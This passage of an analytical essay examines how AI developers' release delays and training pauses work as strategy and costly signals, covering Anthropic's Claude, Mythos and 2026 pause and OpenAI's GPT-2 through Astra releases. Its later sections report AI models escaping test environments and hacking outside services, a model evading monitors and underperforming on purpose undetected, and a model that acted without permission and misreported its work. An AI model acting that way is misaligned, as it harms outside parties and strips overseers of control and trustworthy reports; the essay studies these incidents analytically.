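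OpenAI has added parental controls, but there is little sign that the lawsuits have driven users away. A year after the Raines sued, ChatGPT still had more users than Gemini. ChatGPT's share of American prompts had fallen by then, but Gemini's improvement explains the drop at least as well as the lawsuits do. So far, the gravest alleged harms have been to users and other people, and OpenAI has faced legal expenses that it can afford.

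### The case for learning in public

OpenAI defends releasing models early by arguing that the public finds faults that testers miss. In March 2022 the company described what it had learned from customers of GPT-3, an earlier language model. It had worried most about political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

Public release can expose rare faults that testing is likely to miss. If a serious fault appeared in one conversation in a million, the crowdworkers who held 14,400 conversations with LaMDA would have had about a 1.4% chance of encountering it. A million users, each having one conversation a day, would encounter it about once a day.

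OpenAI has also argued that society adapts better to gradual improvements than to a sudden leap. If developers had kept chatbots private until 2026, schools, courts and parents would have had to deal with far more capable systems with no experience of weaker ones.

The argument works best when a fault is easy to see and quick to fix. Tay's posts were public, so Microsoft knew about them within hours. A teenager's dependence on a chatbot grows in private over months, and the company may learn of it only from a lawsuit. Public release does expose the fault in such a case, but only after a family has been harmed.

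A firm must also act on what it learns. In February 2023, Microsoft found that Bing's chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, behaved worst in long conversations. In August 2025, after the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The two problems are not identical, but OpenAI had two and a half years of warning that a chatbot could behave worse as a conversation grew longer.

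Sometimes testers do notice the fault before release. In November 2022 a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about rude replies from a chatbot called Sydney, three months before Microsoft launched it in the new Bing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse some of their harmful ideas. It withdrew the update within days and later said some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had released it anyway because its measurements and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

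A company can get much of the benefit of early release without launching to everyone. A trial with ten thousand adults who know they are testing a chatbot would expose many faults, and the company could stop it at any time. Meena's team asked Google for something similar in 2020. OpenAI's argument for gradual deployment is therefore a good criticism of Google's refusal to allow even limited trials, but a weaker defence of a service that anyone, including a child, could join on the first day.

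### Whom reputational risk deters

Character.AI and OpenAI fit the idea that start-ups fear a bad reputation less than established companies do. Neither had an older business that a chatbot could damage. Their early embarrassments did not stop investors from funding them, and serious lawsuits came two to three years after their launches, when the founders had already gained users, money or both.

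Microsoft and Meta were among the largest companies in the world when they released Tay, Galactica and Bing, so size alone does not explain how much reputation a firm risks. Google stood out in 2022 less for its size than for its dominance of search, the business in which a chatbot's errors would hurt most. Microsoft had a small share of that market and could treat Bing almost as a start-up would. Meta could do the same with Galactica in science. Reputational risk therefore depends on what a firm has to lose in the market it is entering. Concern for reputation evidently still affected Meta and Microsoft after launch, since they withdrew or restricted their products within days.

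A start-up gradually develops the same fears as it succeeds. In 2022, OpenAI had little money or property that it could lose in court. By late 2026 it had a famous brand and great wealth, which make it an attractive defendant and give it far more to protect.

An unsuccessful start-up may never pay the full cost of releasing early. The penalty in the release game makes a start-up wait only if it expects to be able to pay it. Character.AI's listed assets were at most $100 million, so a $500 million judgment would have cost its owners no more than a $100 million one. Google could have paid either in full. The threat of damages is therefore weakest for small firms with little money, which also have the least reputation to lose.

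Lawmakers could narrow this gap by requiring companies to carry liability insurance before they release a chatbot to the public. An insurer that had to pay for the harm would want to know how the company had tested its chatbot and whether children could use it.

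## Anthropic's delays: the first Claude, Mythos and the 2026 training pause

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people, with no older product to protect and little reputation to lose. In the release game, such a firm does best by releasing early, but Anthropic kept its first Claude from the public for more than half a year. In 2026, when investors valued it at around a trillion dollars, the company restricted another model for four months and then postponed training the next one.

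### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had just finished training Claude, and the team that built it was in awe of it, but Amodei decided not to release it. He knew that a release could make the company rich and famous but feared the consequences, according to Perrigo's 2024 TIME article, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*. Anthropic kept testing Claude internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The delay lasted seven to nine months, depending on when in the summer training finished.

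Anthropic waited because it wanted more time for safety tests and did not want to set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei stressed the race on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026. He explained Claude's release by the start of the race rather than by Claude having become safe enough. According to NDTV, he said that once another company had released its chatbot, Anthropic concluded that the arms race had "kicked off" and that it could release its own.

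Anthropic was worried about how other companies would respond, so its delay lost much of its purpose when ChatGPT came out. Google's executives, by contrast, worried mostly about what a chatbot would do to Google and its users, and those worries would have applied whatever OpenAI did.

Perrigo wrote that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told Kamath that it was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Both estimates are plausible, since OpenAI became the early leader in chatbots and stayed there. But both depend on whether Anthropic could have done what OpenAI did with Microsoft's backing. A company of 50 people might have struggled to serve a million new users in five days, and a larger rival could then have overtaken it.

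The delay seems to have done less harm to Anthropic's technology. Perrigo notes that Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable publicly available model. Anthropic had therefore caught up in model quality within a year of its first release, but not in chatbot users. Google's losses followed a similar pattern.

Amodei says of the decision to delay Claude that "probably the world gained a few months". If Claude had caused the same excitement in August 2022 that ChatGPT caused in December, the race would have started about three months sooner. The delay can't have gained much more than that, because OpenAI started the race at the end of November anyway.

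Some people have long suspected that delaying Claude gained less, because OpenAI knew about Claude and hurried. This is conjecture, and the best support is an anonymously sourced Reuters report that OpenAI had considered waiting until March 2023 but hurried because of rumours. OpenAI might have launched early for other reasons.

Even if the rumours did matter, Amodei could still be right, because the two claims use different baselines. On this account, withholding Claude delayed the race by about three months compared with releasing it in August. But building it and letting word get out may have brought the race forward by almost four months compared with never building it, though OpenAI still chose to launch.

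It is also unclear how much good the extra months did. Anthropic used them for testing, but the governments, schools and rival companies that might have prepared for public chatbots did not know they had extra time. Perrigo writes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to risks Amodei had worried about for years. An earlier launch might have alerted them sooner.

Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly. He said he wanted to change the incentives so that no company faced this choice.

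### Delay as a costly signal

A delay may persuade people that a company is serious about safety, but only if they hear about it. Any company can claim to be careful, so the claim is more believable when the company gives up something that a careless company would not. Economists and scholars of international relations call this a costly signal.

Suppose that a reputation for safety is worth 10 to a firm, because it makes recruitment easier and regulators friendlier, and that a delay costs 20 in lost sales. A firm that cares only about profit will not delay, because it would lose 10. A firm that also values the harm it prevents at 15 will delay, because 10 + 15 is more than 20. Observers who see a delay can infer that the firm cares about more than profit. But if the reputation were worth 25, both firms would delay, and observers could not tell from the delay which kind of firm they were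 seeing.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied this idea to AI. It distinguishes four ways to make a signal costly. A government or company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can also incur sunk costs at the outset, instalment costs that it must keep bearing later, or reducible costs, which come at the outset but may be recovered over time.

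Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an instalment cost, because the company accepted the loss of future revenue. They contrasted its restraint with the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to encourage at other companies. But they thought few people had noticed the signal, since Anthropic had explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website. Altman complained about the comparison to Toner, who was on OpenAI's board, shortly before the board briefly removed him.

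The amount Anthropic eventually lost by delaying probably exaggerates how strong the signal was, because the signal's strength depends on the loss Anthropic expected when it made the decision. In the summer of 2022, hardly anyone, even at OpenAI, expected a chatbot to be worth billions. Amodei does say that Anthropic and a couple of other companies "could see the power of the models", so he may have expected a larger loss than most people would have. But he said this in 2026, after everyone had seen that power.

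Perrigo reports that many people concerned with AI safety came to see Amodei as more credible than Altman because Anthropic had withheld Claude. By then, Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion and grown to around 500 employees. It is impossible to say how much of this growth came from its reputation for caution, but that reputation probably made up for some of what Anthropic lost by delaying.

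### Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei gave these dates in an October post on X, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The stated reason for the delay was that Anthropic needed stronger safeguards against people using the models for hacking.

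Anthropic used the time to build those safeguards, while partners in its Glasswing scheme got early use of the models for defence. On 2 June Anthropic said it was extending the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to the blogger eido-askayo (2026) in *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*. These organisations joined only weeks before the public could use Fable 5, the version with added safeguards.

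The more important deadline for defenders, however, was the release of a comparable model without safeguards, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop attackers from using it. In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies might have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar protection.

The first sign of this came after four months. Constantin reports that in October, about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, the company said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The comparison covers only one skill, and it comes from Anthropic, which has reasons to emphasise the danger of its competitors' models. If it is accurate, the first partners had around half a year after Anthropic announced the Mythos preview in April before a similar tool appeared that Anthropic did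 not control. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in February without safeguards, the partners would have had no head start.

The unilateralist's curse gives a firm the most reason to wait when, as here, it alone has a dangerous model. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI was able to launch its own chatbot within months of Anthropic's decision to wait.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", but he did not give the lead's exact length. Anthropic was about eight months ahead of GLM-5.3 in hacking alone, so the four-month delay used up half of that lead. Amodei says American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay might have used up nearly all of Anthropic's lead over them.

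Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious damage. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. The table's second-quarter figure comes from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and its third-quarter figure comes from MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction and division.

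| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | – | Small group of partners at most |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 145% | Partners, then the public from June |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | The public, with added safeguards |

Anthropic's revenue therefore grew fastest while it was withholding its best model from most customers. The second quarter was also the first of the six quarters in the company's filing in which it made an operating profit. Withholding the model did not necessarily help, though. Customers were rapidly buying more of the other versions of Claude, and they might have bought still more if Mythos had been available. But if Anthropic was already selling nearly all its computing power, Mythos would mostly have replaced sales of its other models, and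 the delay would have cost the company little.

Some of the harm from the delay may have come later. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others. He mentions the strength of OpenAI's Astra, customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models and problems with how Fable retains data. An earlier public launch might have won customers before Astra arrived, but it would not have fixed the other two problems.

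The restriction also applied only to outsiders, so Anthropic's own staff, who rely heavily on the company's models, could use Mythos. According to an Anthropic document summarised by Fudan University, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software as of May 2026, when Mythos was still restricted. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. It is unclear from the summary which versions of Claude did the work, and more code does not mean proportionally more progress, but a better model would presumably have been useful.

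This changes what Amodei's claim can mean, because refusing to sell Mythos did not shorten Anthropic's model lead and may even have lengthened it. Rivals can train their models on a public model's answers, a technique known as distillation, but they could not do this with Mythos because they had no access to it. Anthropic gave up several months of selling a model that its competitors could not match, which is a real sacrifice but a smaller one than falling behind in research.

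### What Anthropic postponed in November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November described several decisions, and the six-week period applied to only one of them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the training delay and the 14-day rule, and Johnson quotes the passages on releases and internal use.

| Decision | What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason given |
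|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |
| Release pause | General availability of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were below the necessary standard |
| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |
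| Research wait | Use of each new frontier-advancing model to improve future ones | 14 days | A first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement |

A misuse classifier is a program that screens a model's prompts or answers for signs of a dangerous purpose. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

None of these delays took a product away from customers. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay did not affect Anthropic's existing models, and Scripps News notes that the company had kept releasing updates to Mythos and Fable in recent months. Anthropic would lose any sales from the training delay later, when customers have to wait longer for the next generation of models. It could lose sales from the release pause immediately, but Amodei did not name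 the models or say how long their launches had been delayed.

Anthropic used the extra six weeks partly to move more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. They were roughly 2% of the company's staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, but a much larger share of the people who make its models more capable. If they stay in their new jobs, some of the slowdown in this work will continue after January. Anthropic was also setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights from theft.

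Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese company.

The faster Anthropic's research moves, the more progress it loses by delaying. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by the research organisation METR, which reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all research stopped, a six-week delay at that rate would lose as much progress as a twelve-week delay the year before. Anthropic postponed only pretraining, so its researchers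 could still improve existing models through further training and prepare a better design for January.

The 14-day wait will probably slow Anthropic less. Amodei described it as experimental, and it covers only research meant to make future models more capable. Developers normally spend some time testing a new model, so if Anthropic's tests take two weeks, the rule adds no delay, though it would still prevent the company from skipping those tests when it is in a hurry.

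### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the filing required before a company sells shares to the American public, described the same dilemma to investors in more commercial terms. According to Mowshowitz's reading of it, the company's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its models improve their successors, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The 14-day rule, which Anthropic adopted five weeks later, adds a small delay to that process.

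In the filing, Anthropic also warns of moving too fast. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports the company's statement that its models might develop so quickly that it could not put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives. The company cannot promise that its judgements about whether a model is safe enough to release will be right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It added that its own precautions would leave some of the risk in place if other companies did not adopt similar ones, which they might not.

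Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about a risk is weak evidence that they expect it to happen. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, still saw a governance problem in a company that asks investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

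Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that, apart from letting in embedded evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The November essay partly disproved this by reporting that Anthropic had postponed training without first asking its competitors to do the same. But the delay was only six weeks, and Amodei wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

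### Can anyone check the delay?

In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether anyone could know that the announcement was not "safety-washing". He suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would naturally spend the next weeks on the later stages of their training. It could then present an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice.

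Other readers doubted that Anthropic would risk this. One thought an employee would expose a false claim, and another thought the company would be throwing away its credibility for a very small gain. Anthropic had also listed its shares eleven days earlier, which gives it a legal reason not to mislead investors about its next product. These are good reasons to believe that the delay happened, but weaker reasons to believe that it hurt Anthropic as much as Amodei implies, because an exaggeration about a company's own plans is hard to prove.

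Outsiders with enough access could check some of it. Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access", and they could look at how the company is using its computers to confirm that no large pretraining run is under way. It would be harder to confirm that Anthropic would have started one in November without the new safety standard. They would need plans written before the decision, and even honest plans for training a large model often slip. Until someone publishes such a check, the delay is a weaker signal than the unreleased Claude, because people could see OpenAI taking the market that Anthropic had left open.

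### Did investors reward it?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out and closed at $106.45. If investors were rewarding caution, the delay may not have hurt the company, and other developers would have a reason to copy it.

A major competing explanation is that the index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its main global indexes after trading closed that day. Many funds copy these indexes and must buy the shares of any company that joins, regardless of its training schedule. Other investors often buy beforehand, expecting the price to rise. Anthropic's shares had gained about 11% on the previous Friday and were up more than 3% before Monday's trading began, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

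Other things also pushed the price up. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, rose 1.45% that Monday, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) also mentions new buy recommendations from analysts, and bargain-hunting after the shares had fallen below their initial offering price of $83. It lists the safety essay as a cause too, saying that the essay eased some investors' concerns about how Anthropic develops its models. MarketBeat, by contrast, classed the delay as neutral news.

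Nobody can separate these effects using one day's price. The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, but it does not show that investors reward companies for waiting.

### The race to the top and its critics

More broadly, Amodei defends these decisions by arguing that they influence other companies. Companies compete for employees, customers and favourable press, he argues, so a practice that attracts these to one company puts pressure on the others. He acknowledges that although the strategy works best for the company in the lead, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

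Critics focus mostly on that second effect. Some of those Perrigo cites say that Anthropic does important safety research but increases dangerous competition by building frontier models at all. The rumour that may have hurried OpenAI in 2022 is a possible example. On this view, Anthropic's delays would have to slow the field by more than its models speed it up, not just last longer than its rivals' delays would have. Nobody has measured how much the delays or the models change the field's pace.

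Another objection is that a company can abandon a voluntary practice whenever it becomes too expensive. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told Perrigo in 2024 that safety policies like Anthropic's could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Anthropic loosened its policy in 2026.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised Anthropic's response to a dispute over a draft safety bill. Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. The list included the Mythos delay and a set of biological safeguards so strict that, according to Amodei, biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point for their own products. Constantin reports that Amodei conceded Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

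The list is evidence that Anthropic has sometimes put safety before sales, although Amodei chose the examples and nobody has audited the costs. It is much weaker evidence about whether other companies followed Anthropic's example. If rivals do win customers by advertising looser biological safeguards, they are competing by being less cautious.

Companies have copied Anthropic's written commitments more readily than its delays. After Anthropic published its safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators, an accord between the White House and leading AI companies recommended similar steps. A safety policy barely restricts a rival until a model crosses one of its limits, whereas a delay means losing sales or research time immediately. Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 led no competitor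 to do the same, and hardly any could have followed it, because Anthropic did not publicise the decision until the race had begun.

Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon in the autumn of 2026 is the closest thing to an imitation of Anthropic's Mythos delay. Google also gave its model to specialists in cyber defence first, but it waited thirteen days, whereas Anthropic waited about four months. Google may have been following Anthropic's example or responding to the same danger.

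## OpenAI's delays, from GPT-2 to GPT-6.1 Astra

The practice of giving a powerful model to chosen partners before the public predates Mythos. OpenAI did it in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing English. OpenAI was then a research laboratory with almost nothing to sell. By 2026 it ran the world's most popular chatbot, and that summer and autumn it paused training twice and cancelled a launch. Its history therefore shows how what a firm gives up by waiting changes as it goes from barely competing in a market to leading it.

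### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but published only its smallest version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that holding back the full version would give researchers time to discuss the consequences. Over the next nine months it released larger versions one at a time.

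| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Others replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built his own version and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published a model the size of the full GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. This is the unilateralist's curse in practice, since Leahy's decision not to publish stopped mattering once someone else published. For the last eleven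 weeks of the staged release, anyone could already download a model close to the one OpenAI was withholding.

When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because spammers have no reason to report which tools they use. But the replica had been available since August without visible scandal, and respondents to a Cornell survey rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version half its size (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger of this model.

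The delay also did OpenAI very little harm. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost no customers, and no rival used those nine months to build a popular product. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, and it did make OpenAI better known. It also set a precedent that Meena's team cited when asking Google for a limited release.

### GPT-4, and whether leaders can afford to wait

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. During those seven months, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The company said GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, to answer requests for forbidden content.

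OpenAI led the chatbot market for only the second half of this wait. After ChatGPT's launch, it had a hugely popular product running on an older model, so it gave up little revenue by waiting longer. In an invented example, a firm's old model earns 100 a month and its new one would earn 120, so each month of delay costs the firm 20. A newcomer with no product, whose first model would earn 60 a month, loses all 60. Economists call this the replacement effect, because a leader's new product partly replaces its own sales.

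The leader keeps this advantage only while its customers have no better product to switch to. In early 2023 they had few alternatives. Anthropic released Claude on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and Google opened Bard a week later. If either company had offered a chatbot as good as GPT-4 in January, OpenAI would have risked part of the 100 as well as the extra 20.

OpenAI also considered how its rivals would react to GPT-4. The model's system card, a report on its risks, gives fear of speeding up a race as one reason for the long wait before release. The forecasters OpenAI consulted predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, but OpenAI did not delay further. Some people had already used GPT-4 before the official release, because Microsoft had put an early version into Bing five weeks earlier as the chatbot known as Sydney.

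### Shorter tests and an open-weight delay

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, though it led the market, had been giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

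Automated testing is reasonable for faults that testers already know how to look for, but poorly suited to abilities that took people two months to notice. OpenAI most likely hurried because its position had changed. It still had the most users, but several companies now had comparable models, so a slow launch put its existing sales at risk.

Three months later OpenAI did postpone a release. It had planned to publish an open-weight model in mid-July 2025, after putting it off in June because of what Altman called an unexpected research result. On 11 July he announced that OpenAI would postpone it again to run more safety tests, because the release would be irreversible. The same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, and Alibaba and Zhipu released others before the end of the month. OpenAI published its model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

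In tests more demanding than usual, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what a capable criminal might achieve after downloading it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they reported that the resulting model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added only marginally to the biological abilities of existing open models. Under this comparison, each powerful model that a rival publishes reduces the extra harm a new one can do, so the Chinese releases made OpenAI's release easier to justify.

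Chinese developers gained some attention from those three weeks, but they had gained much more from OpenAI's earlier choices. Gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. By then, companies that wanted to run a model on their own computers had long been used to getting one from other developers.

### The summer pause of 2026

In all these cases OpenAI treated release as the dangerous moment. That stopped making sense in July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Postponing a launch could not have prevented this, because it happened inside OpenAI's research programme. The company later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products, which were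 stronger than those on the models its researchers were using, would have stopped the attack.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It described both steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

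Monitoring its models may set OpenAI back more than the two weeks did. Whenever its models use tools in training or evaluation, OpenAI now has programs check what they do and, where possible, how they reason. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. On a fixed budget, a firm that monitors this way can do only 100 ÷ 120, or 83%, as much of that work. Over a year, it would lose about two months of the monitored work. A competitor that skips the monitoring gains that much every year, even if OpenAI never announces a pause. Two months is an upper estimate for research as a whole, because OpenAI does not need to monitor everything its computers do and the overhead varies a good deal between tasks.

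The pause is also weaker evidence of concern for safety than Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. A company whose models have just broken into other firms' systems has to repair its defences even if it only cares about avoiding another lawsuit.

### Astra goes on sale with parts held back

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it decided that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks but did not give the original launch date, so outsiders cannot calculate the full delay.

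OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. The Next Web (2026) reports that access went first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

By OpenAI's measurements, the extra weeks seem to have produced a better-protected product. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that people had disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack. These gave a model the chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

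But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which the monitoring programs read, and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI considered this acceptable because Astra broke rules less often overall. An equally careful company might have waited until the monitoring improved.

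In November OpenAI placed tighter restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber, a version built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers got it at first, while an older version became available to every customer in the same access scheme. This resembles the release of GPT-2, when OpenAI held back the strongest model while making weaker ones available. The danger was easier to demonstrate than it had been with GPT-2. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and that 588 of them were previously unknown.

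### Eleven days in September

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent a query to a public chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded, finding unknown flaws in software OpenAI relied on, moving between its systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to do this while hiding their activity from its monitors. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without realising it was a security problem. They released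 updated versions after OpenAI told them, so the pause also benefited people who have never used an OpenAI product.

How well the repairs work is less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

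OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms slow down together only if each can quickly see what the other is doing. A competitor that had matched OpenAI's pause and waited for the announcement before restarting would have lost those three weeks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled, then replaced

On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI said it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the launch and set no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which cites Reuters. The Wall Street Journal had therefore correctly reported that OpenAI had shelved the model, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay. In mid-November, days before Anthropic listed its shares,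 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

For customers, "delay" was a roughly accurate description. People who expected a better Astra in October got one in November, between two and seven weeks late. If OpenAI reused the base model, as it had hoped to, GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of the model it cancelled.

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were closely related to its improvements. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs alone and was less "lazy". But it sometimes carried on without checking with the user, even when that meant using outside services in risky ways, and it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persisting when a task gets hard and respecting limits, both of which the company wants from a model.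 A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model in training for getting past obstacles also teaches it to treat asking for permission as an obstacle.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. A business that lets a model work on its files needs an accurate account of what the model changed. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model, and a successor that scored worse on deception would have undermined that claim. OpenAI also had political reasons to be cautious that week, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. But OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to open, and a company concerned only with publicity might have wanted a new flagship model to promote there.

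### Looking for the cost

OpenAI went on selling and launching other models throughout. The launches in the table come mostly from OpenAI's own list of releases.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What it launched in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
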